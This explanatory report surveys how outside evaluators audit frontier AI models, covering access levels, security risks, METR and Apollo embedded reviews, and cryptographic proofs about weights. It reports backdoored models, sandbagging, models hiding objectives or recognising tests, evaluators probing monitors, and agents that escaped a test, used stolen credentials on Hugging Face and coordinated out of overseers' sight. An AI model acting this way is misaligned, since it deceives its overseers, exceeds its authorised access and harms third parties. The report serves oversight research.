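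*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports a more recent, encouraging result about one kind of tampering, in which an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training examples. The paper proves that if training can teach the model a secret trigger from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the trigger by the same procedure. Making the trigger too complex for the defender to learn would also prevent the attacker from installing it. Experiments on four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, were consistent with the proof.

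Even with the weights, the defender still needs to get examples of the trigger from another source. The result is most useful to an honest developer whose data an outsider has poisoned. It gives a regulator little protection against a dishonest developer, who also controls the weights and the random numbers used in training.

### Blind tests with planted flaws

Neither proof shows how often competent auditors find flaws in practice. Researchers measure this by training a model to have a hidden trait and then asking auditors who do not know the trait to find it.

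In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave four teams a model that they had trained to exploit weaknesses in how its training was scored, and to conceal this. Only some teams had the weights and training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of the teams' skill, and no team could repeat the exercise once it knew the answer.

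*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder exercise, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A model is sandbagging when it hides an ability during a test. One group prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and gave some of them odd habits to mislead the auditors. A second group, of three or four people, had to work out which models were sandbagging.

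The auditors first had 160 person-hours to question the models, read transcripts and examine activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless models as sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models further, they classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

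Further training was more useful than that score suggests. Training on one worked example of a correct answer restored both sandbagging models' full performance on the test it came from. This training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the auditors could not treat every improvement as proof of sandbagging. But a regulator who wants to know whether a model can help with a weapon mainly needs to see its full ability. The reason it scored badly before matters more in an investigation of the developer.

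The exercise cannot give a general detection rate, because it had only one team of auditors and a handful of models. The second round gave the auditors more time as well as more access. The tests had clear right answers, which many dangerous tasks lack. Sandbagging that a model developed by itself might also be harder to undo.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Human auditors are scarce, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI auditor that could repeat the same task many times. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are public. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They made four versions for each behaviour, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

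The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another testing tool | 30.9% |
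| Control over how an answer begins, or over the chat format | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same controls, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| A tool that altered activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The second model helped because the auditor used its tools poorly when left alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered a tool for completing raw text, the auditor never used it.

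Access to the models' internals had mixed effects. On the easiest models to audit, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confession, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The honesty tool often made models admit to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, and the auditor wasted time on false leads. On the hardest models to audit, no tool of any kind raised the success rate more than 2.1 points above that of ordinary chat.

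This does not show that auditors can do without a model's internals. Haiku 4.5 is now an old and fairly weak auditor, and a stronger one might make better use of them. One correct guess in ten is also far too unreliable for a regulator to act on. The best black-box methods needed controls that an ordinary chat window lacks, so a developer would have to provide them. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which has an interest in how much access auditors get, but they released the models so that others can check the results.

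Black-box auditors did worse on a narrower trait in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), finding a model's hidden loyalty only after they were told whom it served.

Questioning can work very well on simpler models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained 32 small models to predict how patients would fare after a stroke, and planted a flaw in 24 of them. One flaw made a model underestimate the risk for one group of patients. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audited each model three times using only its predictions, and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models.

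It also raised many false alarms. The researchers could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% failed, mostly because the irregularity was real but too small to count. Another script, written to look for these kinds of flaw, found all 24. When GPT-6 Astra also had the weights of two unflawed networks, its description of them barely improved, accounting for 95.1% of the variation in their predictions, up from 94.7%.

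A stroke model is much easier to test with queries than a chatbot. The stroke models here had only 25 inputs, and the flawed predictions about patient groups affected at least 6% of patients. Each query also returned an exact number, which is closer to seeing a language model's next-word probabilities than to reading the text it writes.

### A ladder of access

Developers can give auditors access to a model in stages. The table draws on Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy and on *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study of security risks by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026). Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the auditor chooses.

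| Access | What the auditor can test | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Whether the product gives obviously dangerous answers | Little that a customer could not see |
| Safety filters off, and a version not trained to refuse | What the model knows, and how much protection the safeguards add | A version that a dishonest auditor could misuse |
| Raw written reasoning | Whether a poor answer looks like inability, refusal or holding back | Text that a rival could use to train an imitation |
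| Next-word probabilities | How likely the model is to give a rare answer | Clues to the model's size and architecture |
| Activations | Whether there are internal signs of deception, or that the model has recognised a test | Potentially enough to reconstruct parts of the model |
| Fine-tuning | What the model can do once refusals or underperformance are trained away | Ways round the safeguards |
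| Documents and staff | What was in the training data, and how the developer ran its own tests | Data methods, weaknesses in safeguards and know-how |

An auditor who can see a model's next-word probabilities can partly overcome the limits of sampling. Suppose a model gives a specific dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who can only read answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An auditor with the probabilities can multiply them to calculate how likely that exact answer is. However, the result covers only the wording the auditor checked, and a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words.

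Access to activations can help auditors evaluate models that recognise tests. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* proposes training a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations whether the model is being tested or in real use. If the probe does better than chance, the model has information it could use to behave differently in tests, even if its answers look the same. The auditor would still need other evidence that the model does behave differently. In the sandbagging exercise, probes correctly flagged one of the dishonest models but also raised false alarms about harmless ones.

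An auditor does not have to go through the levels of access in order. Fine-tuning was the most effective method in that exercise, and an auditor can do it through an interface without seeing the model's internals.

Charnock and colleagues group the steps into three levels. The lowest includes the first three rows of the table, some basic documents and at least 20 working days. They regard this as the minimum under the EU's Code, although the Code does not define these levels. The middle level adds next-word probabilities, fine-tuning and more detail about the developer's tests. They call this level "clearly within reach" for leading companies. The highest adds full access to the model's internals and much fuller documents. In January 2026 they wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

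Time also limits what auditors can do with their access. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who have three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones.

### What deeper access puts at risk

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote their study for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Their matrix rates how far each of eight kinds of access could contribute to each of eight security problems. These are some of the ratings:

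| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals, including by fine-tuning | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |

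A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that an attack is likely. The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, which develops frontier models, supported the project. The study covers only private evaluators and independent researchers, so the ratings may not fit a government regulator with its own secure computers and legal duties.

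The matrix is still useful because it separates risks that developers often discuss together. Even question-and-answer access is rated "High" for the risk of getting round safeguards, since an auditor who finds a successful attack could leak it. Test results contain no weights, but they can reveal weaknesses and so need careful handling. Changing the internals is the riskiest kind of access overall, according to the study. This is awkward for regulators because that kind of access includes the fine-tuning that worked best against sandbagging.

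Developers have good reason to worry about theft. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends giving outside assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting weights and training data.

Meta had handed out copies of its model, but an auditor seldom needs one. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, a form of structured access that lets an auditor run any analysis on a model without copying its parameters. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer auditors to work on the developer's premises, but think this is not yet feasible.

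The results of an analysis can leak information, so the developer also needs to control what leaves its servers. It can log every operation, block large exports and give auditors accounts that expire automatically. Some useful analyses need little data. For example, three of the white-box tools in AuditBench used activations from just 50 prompts. If an auditor fine-tunes the model, the altered version can stay on the developer's servers until the developer deletes it. These controls make deeper access much safer than handing over the weights, though some risk remains. Black-box access also carries risk. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used large numbers of automated queries to copy the abilities of OpenAI's models.

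The "minimum information necessary" depends on the claim. To check that a model gives no significant help with a biological weapon, an auditor should at least be able to turn off the filters, fine-tune the model and use a version that does not refuse requests. Checking that the developer reported all its tests requires records and interviews. If a regulator suspects that the developer deliberately planted a flaw, even access to the weights may not be enough.

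With remote access, the developer also controls the interface and could return activations from a different model. Deeper access can then lead the auditor to study the wrong model in more detail, unless the auditor can identify the model independently, for example with the secure hardware discussed later.

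## What happened when outside evaluators worked inside AI companies

Since 2025, several AI companies have let outside evaluators read internal documents, question staff and, more recently, work in their offices. This access lets evaluators check claims about a company's conduct that they couldn't settle by questioning a model, and compare what the company publishes with what its staff write for each other. METR, the non-profit that tested early snapshots of Claude, has the longest public record of this work.

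### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of "sabotage", meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) checked that argument against internal evidence. METR read the unredacted report, a draft critique by another Anthropic team, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to place Opus 4 below one of its danger thresholds. METR also interviewed key employees, gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

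Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR found that they were reasonable and fairly small, and that they mostly covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains models and how one generation differs from the next. Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could see which parts of the argument had lost material. Only one group of redactions mattered to METR's judgement, and at METR's suggestion Anthropic added a description of what it had removed there.

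METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests would reveal a model with bad intentions. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. Readers cannot tell from these counts how many objections Anthropic answered with better evidence and how many METR dropped after discussion.

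In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and was more critical. It again agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible. But it found several supporting claims weak, suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had distorted the results, and noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR was confident partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that a regulator would not have when deciding whether to allow a release.

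In May METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

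METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's argument depended substantially on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen during other work. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence. For both 2026 reports, METR published its original review alongside an updated one, so readers can see its objections as they stood before the company responded.

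METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion all three times, but in the third case it thought the company's published evidence was inadequate. Anthropic could accurately report the agreement alone, and a regulator who heard only that would not know about METR's criticism.

### Four companies and a right to leave quietly

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and to non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and asked which non-public facts it could disclose. It then wrote a public report that did not need the companies' approval. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required such approval before publication.

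METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made one very hard to shut down, but it expected that to change substantially within months.

METR is unusually frank in the report about what it gave up to get this access. A company could withdraw at any point before it approved the disclosure of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explained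 that its work depends on good relationships with them.

All four named companies stayed, but readers cannot know whether a fifth left. Even if no company left, the right to leave could have softened the report, because METR knew that a company might withdraw over a disputed redaction. A regulator with limited staff would also have wanted the comparison of companies that METR avoided, to decide which one to inspect first.

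METR has also sent staff into companies to test their defences. It lists two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which evaluators tried to defeat the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. An employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, joined the OpenAI exercise. The evaluators found several new weaknesses at each company. These exercises are better evidence of the value of inside access than a review that ends in agreement, because each company learned of specific weaknesses it could then fix.

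### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, tried to measure how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speed-up came from AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

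METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. One important measure was an index that combines many test scores. METR's main analysis of that index gave these results:

| Analysis | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
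| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and called this judgement substantially uncertain.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had kept the right to tell readers about the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

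On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the company's August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven research.

METR had read a private version of that report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. The public version described a substantial speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which it described as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

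The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it hid how close the company thought it was to the threshold, which an evaluator could not have discovered without the private version. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

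### How to weigh a conclusion when the evidence is hidden

A redaction requires more trust from readers when the hidden evidence is open to interpretation. If METR had seen a log showing that a filter was on during a test, readers would only have to trust METR to read the log correctly. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another competent evaluator might have reached a different figure from the same material, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

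It also matters whether the developer could change the conclusion. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's claim is false, and an evaluator disputes three out of four false claims and one in ten true ones. If the evaluator agrees with the developer, the chance that the claim is false falls to about 6.5%. Hiding the evidence from the regulator does not change this figure, provided the regulator is right about how often the evaluator makes mistakes.

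If the developer can talk the evaluator out of half its disputes, whether or not the evaluator is right, the chance that a claim with a favourable report is false more than doubles, to about 14%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a right to redact evidence does less harm than a right to approve conclusions. Redaction still does harm in the long run, because outsiders who never see the evidence cannot learn how often the evaluator is wrong.

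Readers can also ask whether the company would have preferred a different conclusion. Anthropic had a reason to dislike METR's finding on the warning threshold, so company pressure is less likely to have produced it. It is less clear whether Anthropic would have disliked the estimate of a doubled pace, which alarms people who worry about AI but might be welcome to a company hoping to impress investors.

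The estimate has persuaded people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. The index alone could support a much more modest reading, since the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9. The hidden evidence might justify more confidence, but readers have to trust METR on that.

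A regulator could avoid much of this problem by reading the unredacted assessment, as FDA reviewers read a drug master file. Anthropic said it made the redactions because other developers could use the information, but that reason does not apply to officials who must keep it confidential. A second evaluator could also examine the same evidence separately and publish only whether it agreed.

### The Hugging Face incident and the case for starting earlier

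In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. In its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be acting mainly to learn how the test was scored.

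Apollo Research, a company that tests whether AI models deceive or scheme against their developers, used the incident to argue for earlier access. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The break-in happened much earlier in development, so even a perfect test of the finished model would have come too late to prevent it.

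Apollo Research gives two other reasons. First, many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. An evaluator who has only the model cannot check these. Second, models increasingly recognise tests. When Apollo tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October, the model misbehaved much less than its predecessors. But it once greeted the evaluators who would be reading its reasoning, and it mentioned more often than its predecessors that it might be in a test, which made Apollo less confident in the improvement.

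OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but those evaluators tested versions that OpenAI gave them. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff, could in principle follow training as it happens and look for unreported incidents.

Apollo argues convincingly that late testing has limits, although a claim about the public product still requires a test of the released version. Its argument does not prove that an embedded evaluator would have prevented the break-in. Anthropic's employees had more access than any outsider, yet they missed similar break-ins by Claude until they reread their transcripts. An evaluator would also need enough time to read the right records, and someone at the company would have to act on a warning. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it was already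 preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators more freedom. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence."

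Two people familiar with the talks said both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices might take trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A third person told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

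Both companies disputed parts of this account. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. New firms need Anthropic's approval for their reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes only secret details, and that evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts.

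The fear of leaks is reasonable, and attackers do target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its public systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But few organisations can do this work, and METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Barring a whole organisation from working at two companies would shrink the supply of evaluators and stop them from comparing practices across the industry. Using separate teams within the same organisation would address much of the risk with fewer drawbacks.

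Companies also want time to respond before publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix the problems they find before publication. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a judgement that a company has underestimated a risk, because readers may be relying on the company's version in the meantime.

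Evaluators have started to describe their working conditions in a standard way. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, plans to use it to report the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If other evaluators did the same, a regulator could more easily compare two reviews that reached the same conclusion with very different access.

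### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) presents both sides.

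OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not publish details or link the dismissals to METR or the incident. It later added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied any foul play in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about a new model to a news site.

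Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from the public statements. OpenAI may have had good reasons that privacy or employment law discourages it from publishing, and the three former employees have an obvious interest in their own version. Whoever is right, the dispute could make other employees more cautious, because someone who does not know which conversations with an evaluator are safe will probably say less. A company could reduce that uncertainty by giving staff a written list of what they may share and naming someone who can quickly approve anything else.

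### What OpenAI's four evaluators may see

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of the agreements' scope in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports, after redactions |
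| Goodfire | A model's internals during training, to find and fix faults | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Lessons from the work; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redactions |
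| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | One report, on released models only |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo insisted on what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

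Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week in June. If Apollo can confirm this from logs, it can report the gap. If it has no logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the account, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it may keep a true account out of the report when records are missing.

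Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in the most detail. Its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December. OpenAI must approve each of them and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

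Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. This is a serious restriction, because Apollo's strongest argument for embedded evaluators is that models can be dangerous before release. If Transluce found its most worrying result in an internal model, the board committee would learn of it, but the public would not. The European Commission could ask OpenAI for the full findings under the AI Act, but OpenAI might argue that the Act does not cover an unreleased model.

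OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the evaluators have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

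OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but criticised the retreat from Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord, without mentioning the earlier pledge.

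Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The company wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. The November assessment is the best evidence so far of how this works in practice. METR saw enough to challenge Anthropic's own report, but could show readers only a small part of the most useful evidence.

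### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says an evaluator needs expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company it evaluates. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. The breast implant maker PIP also paid its auditor, TÜV, which missed PIP's fraud for years.

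In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, one AI company said it had paid private consultants for some outside testing and that their payment did not depend on what they found. Paying evaluators regardless of their findings removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract may still hesitate to upset the client.

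Some evaluators take no fee. Transluce is accepting no payment for its OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can survive without payments from the companies it reviews. But it still needs their permission to enter, and it says this influenced the four-company report even though the companies could not veto the text.

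An evaluator may have other commercial ties. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's work looks much like a contract to help OpenAI. That work may well make models safer, but a regulator should treat it as technical assistance, not an independent check on a safety claim.

A regulator could end both kinds of dependence by appointing the evaluator, funding it from a levy on developers and giving it a legal right to enter. Generic drug makers already pay fees that help fund FDA reviews, without choosing their reviewers. The regulator would still have to find enough qualified people, and some of the best candidates would probably have worked for the companies they would be inspecting.

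### Government testers

Public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) do not need fees from developers. AISI runs its own tests and publishes some of the results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) put four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simulations where each worked as a research assistant at an AI company. They looked for attempts to sabotage safety research and checked whether the models could tell the simulations from real use.

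The Decoder reported in 2024 that OpenAI would give the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), early access to its next frontier model. Both the British and American bodies rely on voluntary agreements, so a developer can limit how long they can test a model or which version they see.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. OpenAI also said that outside testing it had organised confirmed the fix in the version it launched. AISI had the expertise to judge the safeguards, but it could not properly run the tests it needed "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration," so it could not confirm that the launched version had the working safeguards.

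## Cryptographic proofs that an answer came from a stated model

When METR tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2, outsiders had to rely on Anthropic to know how closely it matched the model customers later used. Cryptography can remove some of that reliance. A developer can publish a short fingerprint of a model's weights, then prove that a particular answer came from weights with that fingerprint, without revealing the weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that this idea drew considerable attention at the workshop, and describes it as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers could also use it to detect whether an intruder or a disloyal employee had tampered with a model in use.

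### Fingerprints and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba. For "Hello", the string begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work backwards from a hash to an unknown file.

A developer can hash a model's weights and publish the result on the day an auditor tests the model. If the developer later changes even one weight, the new hash will not match the published one. The published hash is a simple commitment, because it binds the developer to one set of weights without revealing them.

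A plain hash lets outsiders confirm a guess. If a developer published the hash of a whole-number test score from 0 to 100, anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched. Nobody could guess a large model's weights, but someone with a stolen copy could confirm that it was genuine. Developers can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to the file before hashing it.

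For a large model, the developer builds a tree of hashes. It cuts the weights into blocks, hashes each block, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. With about a million blocks, the developer can reveal one block and show it belongs to the tree by supplying just 20 other hashes.

An auditor with access to the weights on the developer's premises could hash them and compare the result with the published commitment. A match would show that the auditor had examined the committed file, but not that the developer was using that file to answer customers.

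### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual arrangement. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights and the model's architecture, meaning the number, size and type of its layers. For a given prompt and answer, it then proves this statement:

> There are weights that match this commitment and that, when this architecture runs with them on this prompt, give this answer.

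The developer is the "prover" and the regulator the "verifier". Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true. Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge if someone who knew the verifier's random questions in advance could fake a convincing exchange without the weights. An exchange that can be faked without the weights cannot contain any information about them. A real prover doesn't know the questions in advance, so it cannot fake the exchange this way.

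Proving only that suitable weights exist would mean little, because a hash is much shorter than a model and an enormous number of possible files therefore share each hash. Practical systems aim for a stronger property called knowledge soundness, which means that anyone who can produce an acceptable proof must have such weights.

### How a neural network becomes equations

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. A verifier can check a multiplication without repeating it.

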